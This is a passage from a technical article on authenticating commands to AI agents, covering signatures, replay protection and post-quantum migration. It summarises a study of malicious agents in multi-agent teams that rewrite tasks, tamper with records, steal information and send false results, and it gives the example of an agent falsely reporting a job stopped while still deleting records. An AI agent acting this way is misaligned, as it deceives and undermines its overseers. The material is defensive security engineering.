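| Size | 32 bytes with SHA-256 | 64 bytes |
| Who can forge a command to A17 | Anyone with the shared key, including A17 | Only someone with the controller's private key |
| Policy update for 500 agents | 500 MACs, if each agent has its own key | One signature |
| Value as evidence to a third party | Little, since either end could have made it | Good, if the key was secure |

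The choice between a MAC and a signature depends on who could forge a message. If all 500 agents share one MAC key, an intruder who takes over A18 can give orders to the other 499. Separate keys solve that problem, but A17 could still forge an order to itself to delete current records, so its log would not be evidence of who gave the order. Commands, policy updates and reports should therefore carry signatures. A MAC is enough for heartbeats if the controller, and not just the gateway, holds the key.

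### Fields outside the signature

An attacker can change any part of a message that the signature doesn't cover. Suppose the controller sends agent A17 a command to stop job 42, and signs the body and the times but not the recipient. Each agent numbers its own jobs, and job 42 on agent A18 sends out invoices. An attacker who can write to the queue copies the command and changes the recipient from A17 to A18. The signature is still valid, so A18 stops sending invoices. The attacker can do the same to every other agent that has a job 42.

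The purpose label stops an intruder from passing off a signed receipt as a command. Suppose the controller confirms each report by signing its text and returning it, using the same key as for commands. An intruder in A18 submits a "report" consisting of the exact bytes of a command to A17. The controller signs it as a receipt, and the intruder delivers the signed bytes to A17, which sees a valid command from the controller. The signature scheme has worked as designed, because the controller did sign those bytes. If every signed string begins with its purpose, A17 finds "receipt" where it expects "command" and rejects the message. Using a separate key for each purpose also prevents the attack, and a careful designer does both.

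In the HTTP Message Signatures standard, Backman and colleagues define an optional "tag" that identifies which application a signature is meant for. They warn that an attacker can put the same tag on a signature made with the attacker's own key, so the tag helps only after the receiver has confirmed whose key made the signature.

The other fields each need protection too:

| Field left unsigned | What an attacker can do with a genuine command |
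|---|---|
| Sender | Attribute it to another controller, if A17 doesn't check who owns the key |
| Key identifier | Point A17 to the wrong key, so that it rejects the command |
| Epoch | Relabel a command from an epoch that has ended |
| Nonce | Give a copy a new nonce, so that A17 treats it as a new command |
| Time issued | Make an old command look like the latest one |
| Time of expiry | Keep the command usable for years |
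| Body | Replace "stop job 42" with any other order |

### A signature that covers no part of the message

HTTP Message Signatures shows how a nonce can give a false sense of security. The standard lets the signer choose which parts of a web request to cover, because proxies legitimately change some of them. Both ends build a text called the signature base, with one line for each covered part and a final line for the signature's parameters. The signer signs this text and sends the list of covered parts with the request.

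Appendix B.2.1 of the standard signs a request that posts a short greeting to example.com. The whole signature base is one line:

```
"@signature-params": ();created=1618884473;keyid="test-key-rsa-pss";nonce="b3k2pp5k7z-50gnwp.yemd"
```

The empty brackets are the list of covered parts. The signature proves that someone with the key signed this nonce and this time, but it doesn't cover the greeting, the address or anything else in the request.

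Suppose the controller signs "stop job 42" in this way. An attacker blocks the request before it reaches A17, copies the two header lines that hold the signature and its parameters into a new request that says "delete all records", and sends it. A17 rebuilds the signature base from the parameters it received and gets the same line the controller signed, so the signature is valid. A17 has not seen the nonce before, so the request passes that check too, and A17 obeys. The nonce would have stopped the attack only if the original had arrived first, because A17 would then have recognised the nonce and refused the second request.

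Backman and colleagues discourage empty lists for this reason. The signature in their next example covers the host name, one query parameter and a field called Content-Digest, which holds a hash of the body. This protects the greeting in the body, but not the path or the method, so an attacker could still redirect the request to another function on the same server. Because the signature covers the digest and not the body, a receiver that checks the signature but doesn't hash the body will accept any body the attacker sends with the old digest.

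If the controller sends its commands this way, the signature should cover at least the method, host, path and digest. The standard makes the key identifier, nonce, creation time, expiry time and tag parameters optional, but A17 should reject any command that lacks one of them.

### Linking signed messages into a history

A single signature protects one message, but agents often pass work along a chain, and an intruder in the chain can lie about what happened earlier. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, address this with a protocol they call the Verified Execution Trace. It is for systems without a controller, where a user gives a task to one agent, which does part of it and passes the rest to another. The agent at step i sends this message and signature:

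m_i = (task identifier, time, i, deadline, sender, receiver, work done, work remaining, allowed agents, H(m_{i−1}))

σ_i = Sign(sender's private key, H(m_i))

Each message contains the hash of the one before, computed with the hash function H. The user signs the first message, and every agent adds its own message to the end of the series, called the trace, and forwards the whole trace.

Suppose a task goes from the user to A17, then A18, then A19. If A18 edits A17's results, A17's signature fails. If A19 later removes or replaces A17's message, the hash in A18's message no longer matches. If A18 removes A17's message and computes a new hash for its own, the recipient field still reveals the removal, because the user's message names A17 as its receiver but the next message comes from A18.

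Laws and colleagues prove an integrity theorem about traces that pass an auditor's checks. Except with negligible probability, no feasible attacker can produce such a trace with an honest agent's valid signature on a message it never sent, or with an honest agent's message placed after a different message from the one it originally followed. The proof shows that the first attack would require a forged signature or two messages with the same hash, and that the second would require two such messages. The theorem depends on an unforgeable signature scheme, a collision-resistant hash function, public keys that belong to the right agents, and an auditor who does the checks.

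The paper's results on blame also assume that malicious agents don't collude and that messages between honest agents always arrive unmodified. When a signature check fails, the auditor can't tell whether the sender sent a bad message or the receiver is lying, so it blames both. Under these assumptions, at least one of them is malicious. An attacker on the network can break the second assumption by corrupting a message between A17 and A18, so that both are blamed even though they are honest. TLS between the agents prevents the corruption, but the attacker can still get both blamed by blocking the message until the deadline passes.

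An agent can check a trace in two ways. Sender verification checks the signature on the latest message, along with the user's original request. Full-trace verification checks every signature and hash, so it also detects tampering with earlier messages. Laws and colleagues measured both, found that they added negligible time compared with the language models, and recommend the full check. With full-trace verification, a chain of n agents makes n(n+1)/2 checks in total, so 36 steps need 666 checks. At 41 microseconds each, these would take 27 milliseconds, whereas an ordinary three-step task in their experiments took about 45 seconds. *HDP* similarly reports a full check of a ten-link chain in under 2 milliseconds.

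### Attacks that signatures caught and attacks that they missed

Laws and colleagues tested 13 attacks on teams of four agents, one of them malicious, with 20 tasks and five trials of each. The tasks required the agents to combine information that no single agent had. Without the defence, a malicious agent that handled a task could ruin it every time by returning a false answer or rewriting the user's request. They report that, with the defence, the system detected and correctly attributed 98% of attacks. This figure is an average over two very different mechanisms, cryptographic checks while the task ran and a language model that read the trace afterwards.

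| Caught by | Attacks | Malicious agent among those blamed | Agents blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures and hashes | Rewriting the user's task; tampering with the record of completed work; padding the task with useless text; rewriting the task to make oneself coordinator | 100% for each | 2 |
| Language-model auditor | Giving a false answer, directly or through another agent; passing on a false intermediate result; always choosing the weakest agent; creating an endless loop; four kinds of information theft | 83% to 100%, average 97% | 1 |

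The cryptography detected all four attacks that altered something another party had signed, but could only narrow the blame to two agents. It could not detect the other nine because the malicious agent followed the protocol and signed its own messages correctly. The padding attack was detectable only because the attacker put the text into the user's signed task, and an agent that padded its own results would pass every check.

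The auditor's 97% is harder to interpret. The auditor was told that exactly one agent was malicious and had to name one, so the experiment measured whether it could pick the culprit, not whether it could tell an attack from normal work. The experiment gives no false-alarm rate, and a random choice among four agents would be right a quarter of the time. Accuracy also depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. On seven of the attacks, the auditor found the culprit 96% of the time with the paper's own prompt, but 64% with a prompt adapted from earlier research on failures. It was least accurate on false intermediate results, at 83%.

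The same split would apply on a control plane. If A17 reports "job 42 stopped" while it is still deleting records, its signature on the report is valid. The signature proves that someone with A17's key signed those bytes, but not that the job has stopped or that A17's model was free of an attacker's influence when it wrote the report. To find out whether the job has stopped, the controller needs other evidence, such as the database's own log. The signature is still useful afterwards because it shows which agent made the false report.

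### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

*HDP* and Laws and colleagues both use Ed25519, which has been a sensible default. Its signatures and keys are small, and signing needs no random number. ECDSA, an older scheme, normally uses a secret random number for each signature, and anyone who sees two signatures made with the same number can compute the private key. But Ed25519, like ECDSA, relies on a problem about elliptic curves that a large quantum computer could solve, and recent discoveries by AI companies have made Ed25519's future less certain.

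On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA called the AI companies' discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other US bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

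Anthropic and OpenAI followed with a joint statement on 5 December. In the text that OpenAI published, the companies disclose that:

- each separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models
- the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed
- they do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute, NIST, and are not an immediate threat to the public
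- both companies will move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

The companies say they are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. In their statement, they do not name the affected algorithms, estimate what an attack would cost, or say whether it would let someone decrypt traffic, forge signatures or both.

CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and "valid" and said it concerned algorithms now in use. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that the AI companies had briefed him. Asked what was affected, he answered, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography", according to Gongora's *Digital security*. That would include Ed25519, but it is one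 executive's advice, not an official disclosure. Nobody outside the briefings can tell whether Ed25519 is broken or safe, so a prudent operator will have a replacement ready.

The obvious replacement is ML-DSA, which NIST standardised as FIPS 204. It relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on such problems. The joint statement describes this attack as unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. A cryptographer at IBM who helped to assess the attack said it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to work against the weakest version of ML-DSA, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. He still advised organisations to use the highest security level their applications can support and to make algorithms easy to replace.

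### The cost and timing of replacement

The main drawback of ML-DSA is size. Its smallest signatures, produced by ML-DSA-44, are 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for Ed25519. The NSA requires the largest version, ML-DSA-87, for national security systems. Stern (2026) presented the agency's list of approved algorithms and expected no major revisions to it during the transition.

| | Public key | Signature | "stop job 42" with signature | Signatures on a day's heartbeats from 500 agents |
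|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | 172 bytes | 92 MB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 2,528 bytes | 3.5 GB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 4,735 bytes | 6.7 GB |

This is manageable for a fleet of 500 agents, since even 6.7 GB a day averages about 0.6 megabits per second. The increase matters more on slow radio links and in chains where each agent forwards all the earlier signatures. A ten-step token in *HDP* takes 4 to 8 kilobytes, and ML-DSA-44 would add about 24 more. A command signed with ML-DSA-44 would also no longer fit into a single network packet, which usually holds about 1,500 bytes.

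Replacing key exchange is more urgent, because an attacker can record traffic now and decrypt it later. The recording includes both key shares from the TLS handshake. If the attacker finds a way to compute the secret from them in 2030, they can read everything the controller and A17 sent in 2026, and the operator can do nothing in the meantime to prevent it. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. A customer record or long-lived password may still be useful to an attacker in 2030, though a command such as "stop job 42" will not be.

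A recorded signature gives an attacker no such advantage. Someone who learns in 2030 how to forge Ed25519 signatures can't make A17 obey a false command in 2026. The signatures are safe to use as long as A17 stops accepting them before anyone can forge them, but any agent that still accepts them after that will obey the attacker. US deadlines reflect this difference. An executive order of June 2026 gives the most important federal systems until the end of 2030 to replace key exchange and until the end of 2031 to replace signatures, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026).

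An operator should not treat the extra year as a reason to wait, because whoever learns to forge signatures may not announce it. Replacing key exchange may require only a configuration change. TLS 1.3 supports hybrid methods, which combine a post-quantum algorithm with a conventional one, and the NSA describes upgrading to it as one of the quickest ways to reduce exposure, as iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reported. Replacing signatures takes longer because the organisation needs a new certificate authority, new certificates, and new software and keys on every agent.

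During the change, the controller can sign each command twice, once with Ed25519 and once with ML-DSA. An agent that has the new software should require both signatures. If it accepts either one alone, an attacker needs to break only the weaker algorithm. The agent should ignore any additional signatures. Otherwise, as Backman and colleagues point out, an attacker can add an invalid one and cause the receiver to reject a genuine message. Once every agent has the new software, the operator can remove the old key from the agents' lists.

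Some signatures must stay secure much longer than those on commands. Many devices check their built-in software with a public key that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware, and the NSA warns that such keys may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. A machine that will run agents into the 2030s therefore needs to have a post-quantum key when the organisation buys it. Signatures on archived reports must also last. Once someone can forge Ed25519 signatures, they can fabricate a report from A17 dated 2026, and A17's genuine reports lose their value as evidence. The operator can protect the genuine reports by signing a hash of the archive with a post-quantum key now, before anyone can forge its contents.

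## Rejecting replayed messages with nonces, counters and timestamps

A replayed command still has a valid signature, so agent A17 needs other evidence that the command is fresh. TLS can't provide that evidence when commands pass through a queue. If A17 receives a command at 14:05 to stop job 42, and an attacker with access to the queue delivers the same command again at 14:30, TLS accepts the copy because it arrives in a new record.

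A 2017 attack in Dallas, Texas, shows what can happen when a command link has weak checks. In April of that year an intruder set off the city's 156 emergency sirens, which sounded on and off for about an hour and a half (Stengle, 2017, *Not so silent night*). The city manager blamed a spoofed radio signal and refused to explain the method (The Hacker News, 2017). *Lack of Encryption Causes Dallas Emergency Siren Hack* (Campus Safety, 2017) reported that city staff had not set the system to use an encrypted signal. Hackaday (2017) reported a suggestion that the intruder most likely replayed a recorded signal, but the intruder may equally have composed the control tones from scratch.

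Hackaday added that the city then began to encrypt its control messages. Encryption makes forgery harder but doesn't stop replay by itself. A siren will still respond to a recorded encrypted signal unless the signal contains a value that changes each time and the siren checks it.

### The flaw in the Needham-Schroeder protocol

Experts have missed replays too. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, presented several protocols, one of which lets two parties get a shared key from a server they both trust. Suppose the server has a long-term key K_C in common with the controller and another, K_A, in common with A17. With {X}K standing for X encrypted with key K, the messages are:

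```
1. Controller -> Server:      Controller, A17, N_C
2. Server     -> Controller:  {N_C, A17, K, {K, Controller}K_A}K_C
3. Controller -> A17:         {K, Controller}K_A
4. A17        -> Controller:  {N_A}K
5. Controller -> A17:         {N_A - 1}K
```

K is the new key. The controller's nonce, N_C, comes back in message 2, so the controller knows that the server's answer is new. In messages 4 and 5, A17 uses its own nonce, N_A, to test whether the other end has K.

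But A17 has no evidence that K is new. An attacker who recorded message 3 a year ago, and has since worked out the key it contained, can send it again. A17 accepts the old key and sends its challenge, which the attacker can answer. *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* calls this the classic example of an attack that uses part of one run of a protocol in another. Schroeder, Gifford and Needham later summarised the criticism in *Authentication Revisited*, writing that an enemy could pose as the originator of a secure conversation indefinitely.

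Denning and Sacco (1981), in *Timestamps in key distribution protocols*, described the flaw and proposed that the server include the time, T. According to the Security Protocols Open Repository's *Denning-Sacco shared key*, message 3 becomes {K, Controller, T}K_A, and A17 can reject it if T is too old. The timestamp also makes messages 4 and 5 unnecessary, so the protocol needs three messages instead of five. The original protocol failed despite its two nonces because a nonce is evidence only about what the cryptography ties to it. A17's nonce showed that someone was using K now, but not that the server had just made K.

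### Timestamps with an expiry time

In the simplest method, A17 compares the stop command's times of issue and expiry with its own clock. If the controller's clock and A17's may differ by up to 5 seconds, A17 accepts the command when

time issued − 5 s ≤ A17's clock ≤ time of expiry + 5 s

A17 can therefore accept a command issued at 14:05:00 and expiring at 14:06:00 if it arrives between 14:04:55 and 14:06:05. This 70-second range is called the acceptance window. It opens early because the controller's clock may be ahead of A17's, which can make a command seem to arrive before it was issued.

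With this method, A17 keeps no record of past messages, and the controller sends its command without waiting. However, both ends need accurate clocks, and A17 accepts any number of copies while the window is open. MIT's *replay cache*, a guide to part of the Kerberos login system, gives the example of a client that sends "delete first message in mailbox". If an attacker repeats the command, the server may delete another message, because a different one is now first. On a control plane, an attacker who captures "raise the limit by 1" could replay it to raise one of A17's limits hundreds of times in a minute.

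### Random nonces with a replay cache

To reject copies within the window, A17 can keep a replay cache, a record of the nonces it has already accepted:

1. The controller puts a new random nonce in each command and signs it with the other fields.
2. A17 checks the signature, the sender and recipient, and the two times.
3. A17 looks for the sender and nonce in its cache. If it finds them, it rejects the command.
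4. Otherwise it adds them to the cache, with the time at which the acceptance window closes, and carries out the command.
5. When the window has closed, A17 deletes the entry, because the time check now rejects any copy.

Suppose A17 receives 10 commands a second, each with a lifetime of 60 seconds. The window lasts up to 60 + 5 + 5 = 70 seconds, so the cache holds about 10 × 70 = 700 entries. Each entry takes 24 bytes, 16 for the nonce and 8 for the time, so the cache takes up about 17 kilobytes. Without an expiry time, A17 would have to keep every nonce for as long as it accepted the controller's key.

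Kerberos uses the time, down to the microsecond, in place of a random nonce. *Kerberos V5* (Neuman, 2005) requires the cache to store the client's name with the time, so that two clients can send requests in the same microsecond without one being rejected as a replay. A17 should store the sender's name for another reason. If it looked up the nonce alone, someone else with a valid key could copy the nonce from a command still in the queue into their own message and make A17 reject the original command.

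Random nonces can also coincide by accident. For n messages with nonces of b bits, the chance that at least two match is roughly

n² / (2 × 2^b)

as long as the result is small. With 64-bit nonces, a billion messages give a chance of about 2.7%. With 128 bits, a trillion messages give about 1.5 in 10¹⁵. A collision doesn't let an attacker in, but it makes A17 reject a genuine command.

These figures apply to a receiver that keeps every nonce. At 10 commands a second, it takes about three years to receive a billion messages. A17 compares each new nonce with only about 700 others, so even 64 bits would be ample, but with 32 bits it would reject a genuine command about once a week. A 128-bit nonce is only 8 bytes longer than a 64-bit one, so there is little reason to use anything shorter.

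The cache stops A17 from accepting a command more than once, but an attacker can still delay a command by withholding the original and delivering it just before the window closes. The only defence is a short lifetime, which also makes A17 reject more commands that were delayed without any attack.

### Counters with a sliding window

The controller can instead number its commands to A17. If A17 accepted only numbers higher than the last, it would reject genuine commands that arrived out of order. A sliding window lets A17 accept such commands while still rejecting replays. The IETF, the body behind most internet standards, recommends one in DTLS 1.3, a version of TLS for networks that lose and reorder packets.

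Suppose the highest number A17 has accepted is 1,000 and its window covers 64 numbers. It treats the next command as follows:

| Counter | A17's response |
|---|---|
| 936 or lower | Reject, even if A17 has never seen it |
| 937 to 1,000 | Accept if A17 has not seen it |
| 1,001 or higher | Accept and move the window up |

If 1,003 arrives next, the window becomes 940 to 1,003, and A17 still accepts commands 1,001 and 1,002 if they arrive late. A17 needs no clock or extra messages, and stores only 16 bytes for each sender: 8 for the highest number and 8 for the window, with one bit for each of its 64 places. Counters also show gaps, so A17 can report that it never received command 1,001, which it could not learn from random nonces.

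A counter also lets an attacker withhold a command and deliver it late. If the attacker withholds command 1,001, A17 will still accept it until the highest number reaches 1,065. That takes about 6 seconds at 10 commands a second, but about a month at two commands a day. Commands should therefore carry an expiry time as well as a counter.

DTLS, like TLS, can start its counters at zero because each connection has new keys. Signed commands lack that protection if the controller uses the same signing key for months. If A17 loses its counter in a restart, it will accept every old command again. If the controller loses its counter, A17 will reject new commands until their numbers catch up. Both must therefore save their counters to disk. To avoid writing to disk for every command, the controller can save "2,000" before it uses 1,001 to 2,000, and continue from 2,001 after a crash.

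Some DTLS software lets applications turn off the replay check. In *DTLS 1.3 replay protection of post-handshake messages*, Preuß Mattsson (2023) urged developers to remove that option because using it would be a major security problem in almost all applications.

### Challenge and response

In a challenge-response exchange, the receiver chooses the nonce:

1. A17 sends the controller a new random nonce and asks for commands.
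2. The controller puts A17's nonce in the command and signs it.
3. A17 checks the signature, compares the nonce with the one it sent, deletes it and carries out the command.

An old command contains an old nonce, so A17 can reject it without a clock or a record of past messages. If A17 already polls the controller for commands, it sends the nonce with its request, which adds no round trip, but a stop order has to wait for the next poll. If the controller pushes commands, it must first announce each one and wait for a nonce, which adds a round trip.

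*Replay Prevention in Authentication Systems* objects that a server using this method must remember each client's latest nonce, which wastes space when many clients call rarely. That storage matters to a service with millions of clients, but a controller needs only 8 kilobytes to check reports from 500 agents this way.

A17 should stop accepting answers to a nonce after a few seconds, which requires a timer but not a correct clock. Otherwise an attacker could hold back the controller's answer and deliver it at any later time. The nonce must also be unpredictable. If A17 used 1, 2, 3 and so on, an attacker who could send the controller requests in A17's name could submit a number in advance, collect the signed command, and deliver it when A17 reached that number.

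Microsoft uses this method in a toolkit for AI agents. When the caller asks for freshness, the toolkit sends a 16-byte nonce, which the other agent must include in the data it signs. The toolkit also bypasses its cache of successful handshake results, because otherwise the caller could receive an old result that hadn't been checked with a new nonce.

### Choosing between clocks and nonces

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, compare clocks and nonces for remote attestation, in which one machine gives another evidence about the state of its software. Signed timestamps require synchronised, trustworthy clocks, and the receiver usually also needs evidence of how the sender sets its clock. Many protected areas of processors have no clock of their own, and the software inside them can't trust an outside clock, so nonces are a better choice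 for an agent running there.

With a nonce, only the receiver keeps track of time. It knows that the sender signed the message after the receiver made the nonce, but not when the sender gathered the contents. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a machine that measures values when it starts and stores them until it has a connection and a nonce. A17 could likewise newly sign an hour-old count of deleted records with a new nonce, so reports should state when A17 made each measurement.

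A controller can also combine nonces and timestamps. If A17's clock is reliable but not synchronised, a single nonce exchange can establish its offset from the controller's clock, and later messages can use timestamps. RATS also describes a method based on epochs, which suits messages sent to many receivers.

| Method | State kept by A17 | Extra round trips | Dependence on clocks | Replay it misses |
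|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp with expiry | None | None | Both clocks must roughly agree | Any number of copies within the window |
| Random nonce with cache | About 700 entries in the example | None | The same, to limit the size of the cache | A withheld command, once, within the window |
| Counter with sliding window | 16 bytes per sender | None | None | A withheld command, once, until 64 later ones arrive |
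| Challenge and response | One nonce per open request | One, or none if A17 polls | A timer only | A withheld answer, once, until the timer runs out |

The path a message takes may determine which method to use. In *Question on Loosely Synchronized Router Clocks*, Bellovin points out that challenge and response is impossible when someone several steps from the sender has to check a signed object, and that a timestamp is then probably better than a counter. A17 is in this position when it collects a command from the queue, perhaps after the controller has gone offline. Random nonces, a cache and an expiry time are therefore the best default for the stop command. Challenge and response suits an agent that polls over a direct connection or can't trust its clock.

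### Lost caches, separate caches and wrong clocks

Suppose A17 accepts the stop command at 14:05:10, crashes, and restarts at 14:05:20 with an empty cache. The command doesn't expire until 14:06:00, so an attacker can send it again and A17 will accept it. Neuman requires a Kerberos server that has lost its cache to reject all requests until every request it might have seen is too old. Under this rule, A17 would refuse commands for 70 seconds after a restart.

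A17 can shorten the wait by checking each command's time of issue. Before the crash, it can't have accepted any command dated more than 5 seconds ahead of its clock. After restarting at 14:05:20, it can therefore reject every command dated 14:05:25 or earlier and accept later ones immediately. Even if the controller's clock is 5 seconds slow, A17 will accept new commands 10 seconds after the restart. It should not resume job 42 until then, because the controller can't stop it before then. A17 can avoid the wait by keeping its cache on disk, provided it saves each nonce before acting on the command.

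Separate caches cause a similar problem on the controller's side. Suppose the controller runs on two servers, and A17 sends one of them a signed request for permission to make a payment. An attacker who copies the request to the other server may get a second approval, because that server's cache doesn't contain the nonce. Neuman requires Kerberos servers that share an identity to share a cache, unless their application doesn't need one. The controller could also route all of A17's messages to the same server.

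A shared cache doesn't stop an attacker who blocks a message from reaching its intended receiver and delivers it to a different service. MIT warns that this can work once, because the message isn't in the cache yet. If each service has its own name and the signature covers the intended receiver's name, any other service will reject the message.

A17's clock needs protection because the time check depends on it. Most computers set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol, often without authentication. Malhotra, Cohen and colleagues showed in *Attacking the Network Time Protocol* (2015) that an on-path attacker who hijacks this traffic can quickly change the time on the machines that rely on it. If the attacker sets A17's clock back an hour, commands from an hour ago pass the time check again, and A17 can't recognize them as replays because it has already deleted their nonces. Setting the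 clock forward makes A17 reject every genuine command as expired.

Authenticated time makes both attacks harder. A17 can also save the latest expiry time among the entries it has deleted and reject any command that expires at or before that time. A replay then fails even if the clock goes back.

A fast clock at the controller is harder to deal with. Suppose it is ten minutes ahead, so a stop command signed at 14:05 is dated 14:15. A17 rejects the command because it is dated too far in the future. The operator corrects the clock, stops the job with a new command, fixes the selection rule and restarts the job. At 14:15 the attacker delivers the first command, and A17 accepts it because it never recorded the nonce of the rejected command. Correcting the clock doesn't change the date on a command that is already signed. When A17 receives a validly signed command from the future, it should record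 the nonce until the command's stated expiry and alert the operator. The operator may have signed other future-dated commands that the attacker has withheld, so the safest response is to retire the key or the epoch.

A receiver should also check a message's signature before recording its nonce or counter. If A17 recorded nonces first, an attacker who could read the queue could copy the nonce from a waiting stop command into a message with a false signature and deliver that message first. A17 would reject the false message but keep the nonce, then reject the real command as a replay. If A17 used counters and updated them before checking signatures, one forged message numbered a trillion would make it reject every genuine command with a lower number. The IETF therefore forbids DTLS software to move the window until it has verified the record. Microsoft's toolkit compares a challenge nonce before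 checking the signature, which is safe because a failed comparison changes nothing.

If A17 handles several messages at once, it must look up and record each nonce in a single indivisible step. Otherwise two copies of a message that arrive together could both pass the lookup before A17 records their nonce.

### Why the Verified Execution Trace can delete its records

The Verified Execution Trace, the signed and linked history that Laws and colleagues designed for chains of agents, rejects replayed messages without using a random nonce. Each agent records the pair (task, step) for every message it accepts, and rejects any later message with the same pair. The pair includes the step because an agent may handle several steps of one task. If A17 does step 1 and A18 passes the work back for step 3, A17 would reject the genuine message if it had recorded only the task.

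An agent may delete the pairs for a task once the task's deadline, D, has passed. Laws and colleagues prove that an honest agent still carries out at most one step for each pair:

- Until D, the pair is in the record, so the agent rejects a second message with that pair.
- After D, the pair may be gone, but the agent rejects the message because it checks that the time is no later than D.

The argument requires that nobody can extend the deadline D. The user signs D in the first message, and every agent checks that later messages contain the same value. A malicious agent therefore can't revive an old step by giving it a new deadline.

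The proof holds even if the agent's clock is inaccurate, because the agent uses the same clock to decide when to delete a pair and when to reject a message. If the clock is an hour slow, the agent does both an hour late. The proof does rely on two unstated assumptions, that the clock never goes back and that the record survives a restart. The deadline the user chooses also determines how much the agent must store. An agent that handles one step a minute needs to store 60 pairs if tasks have an hour to finish, and about 10,000 if they have a week.

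Laws and colleagues also use this result to assign blame. An honest agent accepts each step only once, so it signs at most one message for the next agent. If an auditor finds two different, validly signed messages with the same task, step and sender, the sender must be malicious.

That conclusion relies on the assumption that messages between honest agents always arrive. On a real network, A17 may receive no reply from A18 and send its message again. If A17 adds a new timestamp and signs the result, it has produced two different messages for one step and appears dishonest, so it should resend exactly the same bytes.

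### Retries that look like new commands

A retry can also make an agent carry out a command twice, which channel encryption doesn't prevent. Suppose A17 is allowed to run up to four jobs at once, and the operator sends "raise the limit by 1". A17 raises the limit to five and sends an acknowledgement, but an attacker cuts the connection before it arrives. The controller can't tell whether A17 received the command, so it opens a new TLS connection and resends the command with a new nonce, new timestamps and a new signature. A17 then raises the limit again, to six.

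TLS, the signature and the replay cache have all worked correctly, because the second command is genuine and new. If the attacker removes three acknowledgements in a row, A17 carries out the command four times and the limit reaches eight.

Kerberos offers two ways to handle retries on networks that may duplicate messages. The client can make a new authenticator, the part of a request that contains the time, for each attempt, or the server can recognise the duplicate and resend its first reply. On a control plane, only the second approach prevents the limit from rising twice, but A17 has to recognise a retry even when it has a new nonce and signature.

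DTLS solves the same problem for its handshake messages by numbering both the message and the record that carries it. A resent message keeps its number but travels in a record with a new one, so the receiver can accept the record and still discard the message if it has already processed it.

The controller can do the same by adding a ninth field, a command identifier, which it chooses when the operator issues the command. Each retry has a new nonce and new times but the same identifier, and the signature covers all of them. A17 stores the identifier with the result. If the identifier arrives again, A17 returns the stored result as the acknowledgement, without carrying out the command again.

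A17 must store identifiers for longer than it stores nonces. If the controller retries for up to ten minutes, A17 may still accept the last retry 670 seconds after the first attempt, so at 10 commands a second it stores about 6,700 results. A17 should check identifiers in ordinary code before a command reaches its AI model, because the model may turn the same instruction into different actions.

A crash between performing the action and storing the identifier can still cause an error. If A17 raises the limit and crashes before storing the identifier, it will raise the limit again on the next attempt. If it stores the identifier first and then crashes, it may never raise the limit. A17 can avoid both outcomes by keeping the limit and the identifier in one database and changing them in a single transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. Such a transaction can't include an email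 or a payment through an outside service. Some payment services accept an identifier with each request and check for duplicates themselves, so A17 should pass on the identifier it received.

It is also safer to write commands that A17 can repeat without further effect, which programmers call idempotent. "Set the limit to 5" leaves the limit at five however often A17 obeys it. Most commands have a repeatable version:

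| Unsafe to repeat | Safer version |
|---|---|
| Raise the limit by 1 | Set the limit to 5 |
| Delete the first message | Delete message 8812 |
| Stop job 42 | Stop run 3 of job 42 |
| Pay the supplier £900 | Pay invoice 1207 if it is unpaid |

Repeating "Stop job 42" is harmless only while the job remains stopped. If the operator has restarted the job, a late retry stops it again. Naming the run prevents this, because a late retry of "Stop run 3 of job 42" has no effect on the restarted job, which is run 4.

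Even "set the limit to 5" can do harm if it arrives out of order. Suppose the operator sets the limit to 5, then finds a problem and lowers it to 3. If a delayed retry of the first command then arrives and A17 no longer stores that command's identifier, the limit returns to 5. The controller can prevent this by numbering the versions of each policy. A17 then ignores "set the limit to 5, version 18" once it has applied version 19.

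## Using epochs to retire old messages, keys and controllers

An expiry time retires a single message, but an operator sometimes needs to retire many at once, such as everything signed with a stolen key or everything still in transit from a replaced controller. To make this possible, each message carries a number or label for the period, or epoch, in which it was sent. Once an epoch ends, receivers reject every message that carries its label.

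Engineers use the word for three kinds of period, and "stop job 42" depends on all of them:

| | Shared period of time | Lifetime of a set of keys | Term of one controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the command | Epoch 12 | Key K3 | Term 7 |
| What starts it | A signed announcement, perhaps every minute | A new key or set of keys | An election after a controller fails |
| Who may announce it | A time service | Either end of a connection, for its traffic keys; an authority with an offline key, for signing keys | The servers that elect controllers |
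| What its end invalidates | Messages made during the period | Anything the old keys encrypt or sign | The old controller's commands, however recent |

Messages, keys and controllers each need their own field. If one number served for all three, retiring a stolen key would also retire every message in transit, and the service that announces the time could retire a controller. The stop command already has an epoch and a key identifier, so it only needs a new field for the controller's term, which the signature must also cover.

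### Signed markers as a shared clock

A17 can check freshness without an accurate clock by sending the controller a nonce. But to send one policy update to 500 agents, the controller would have to collect 500 nonces, then sign 500 different messages.

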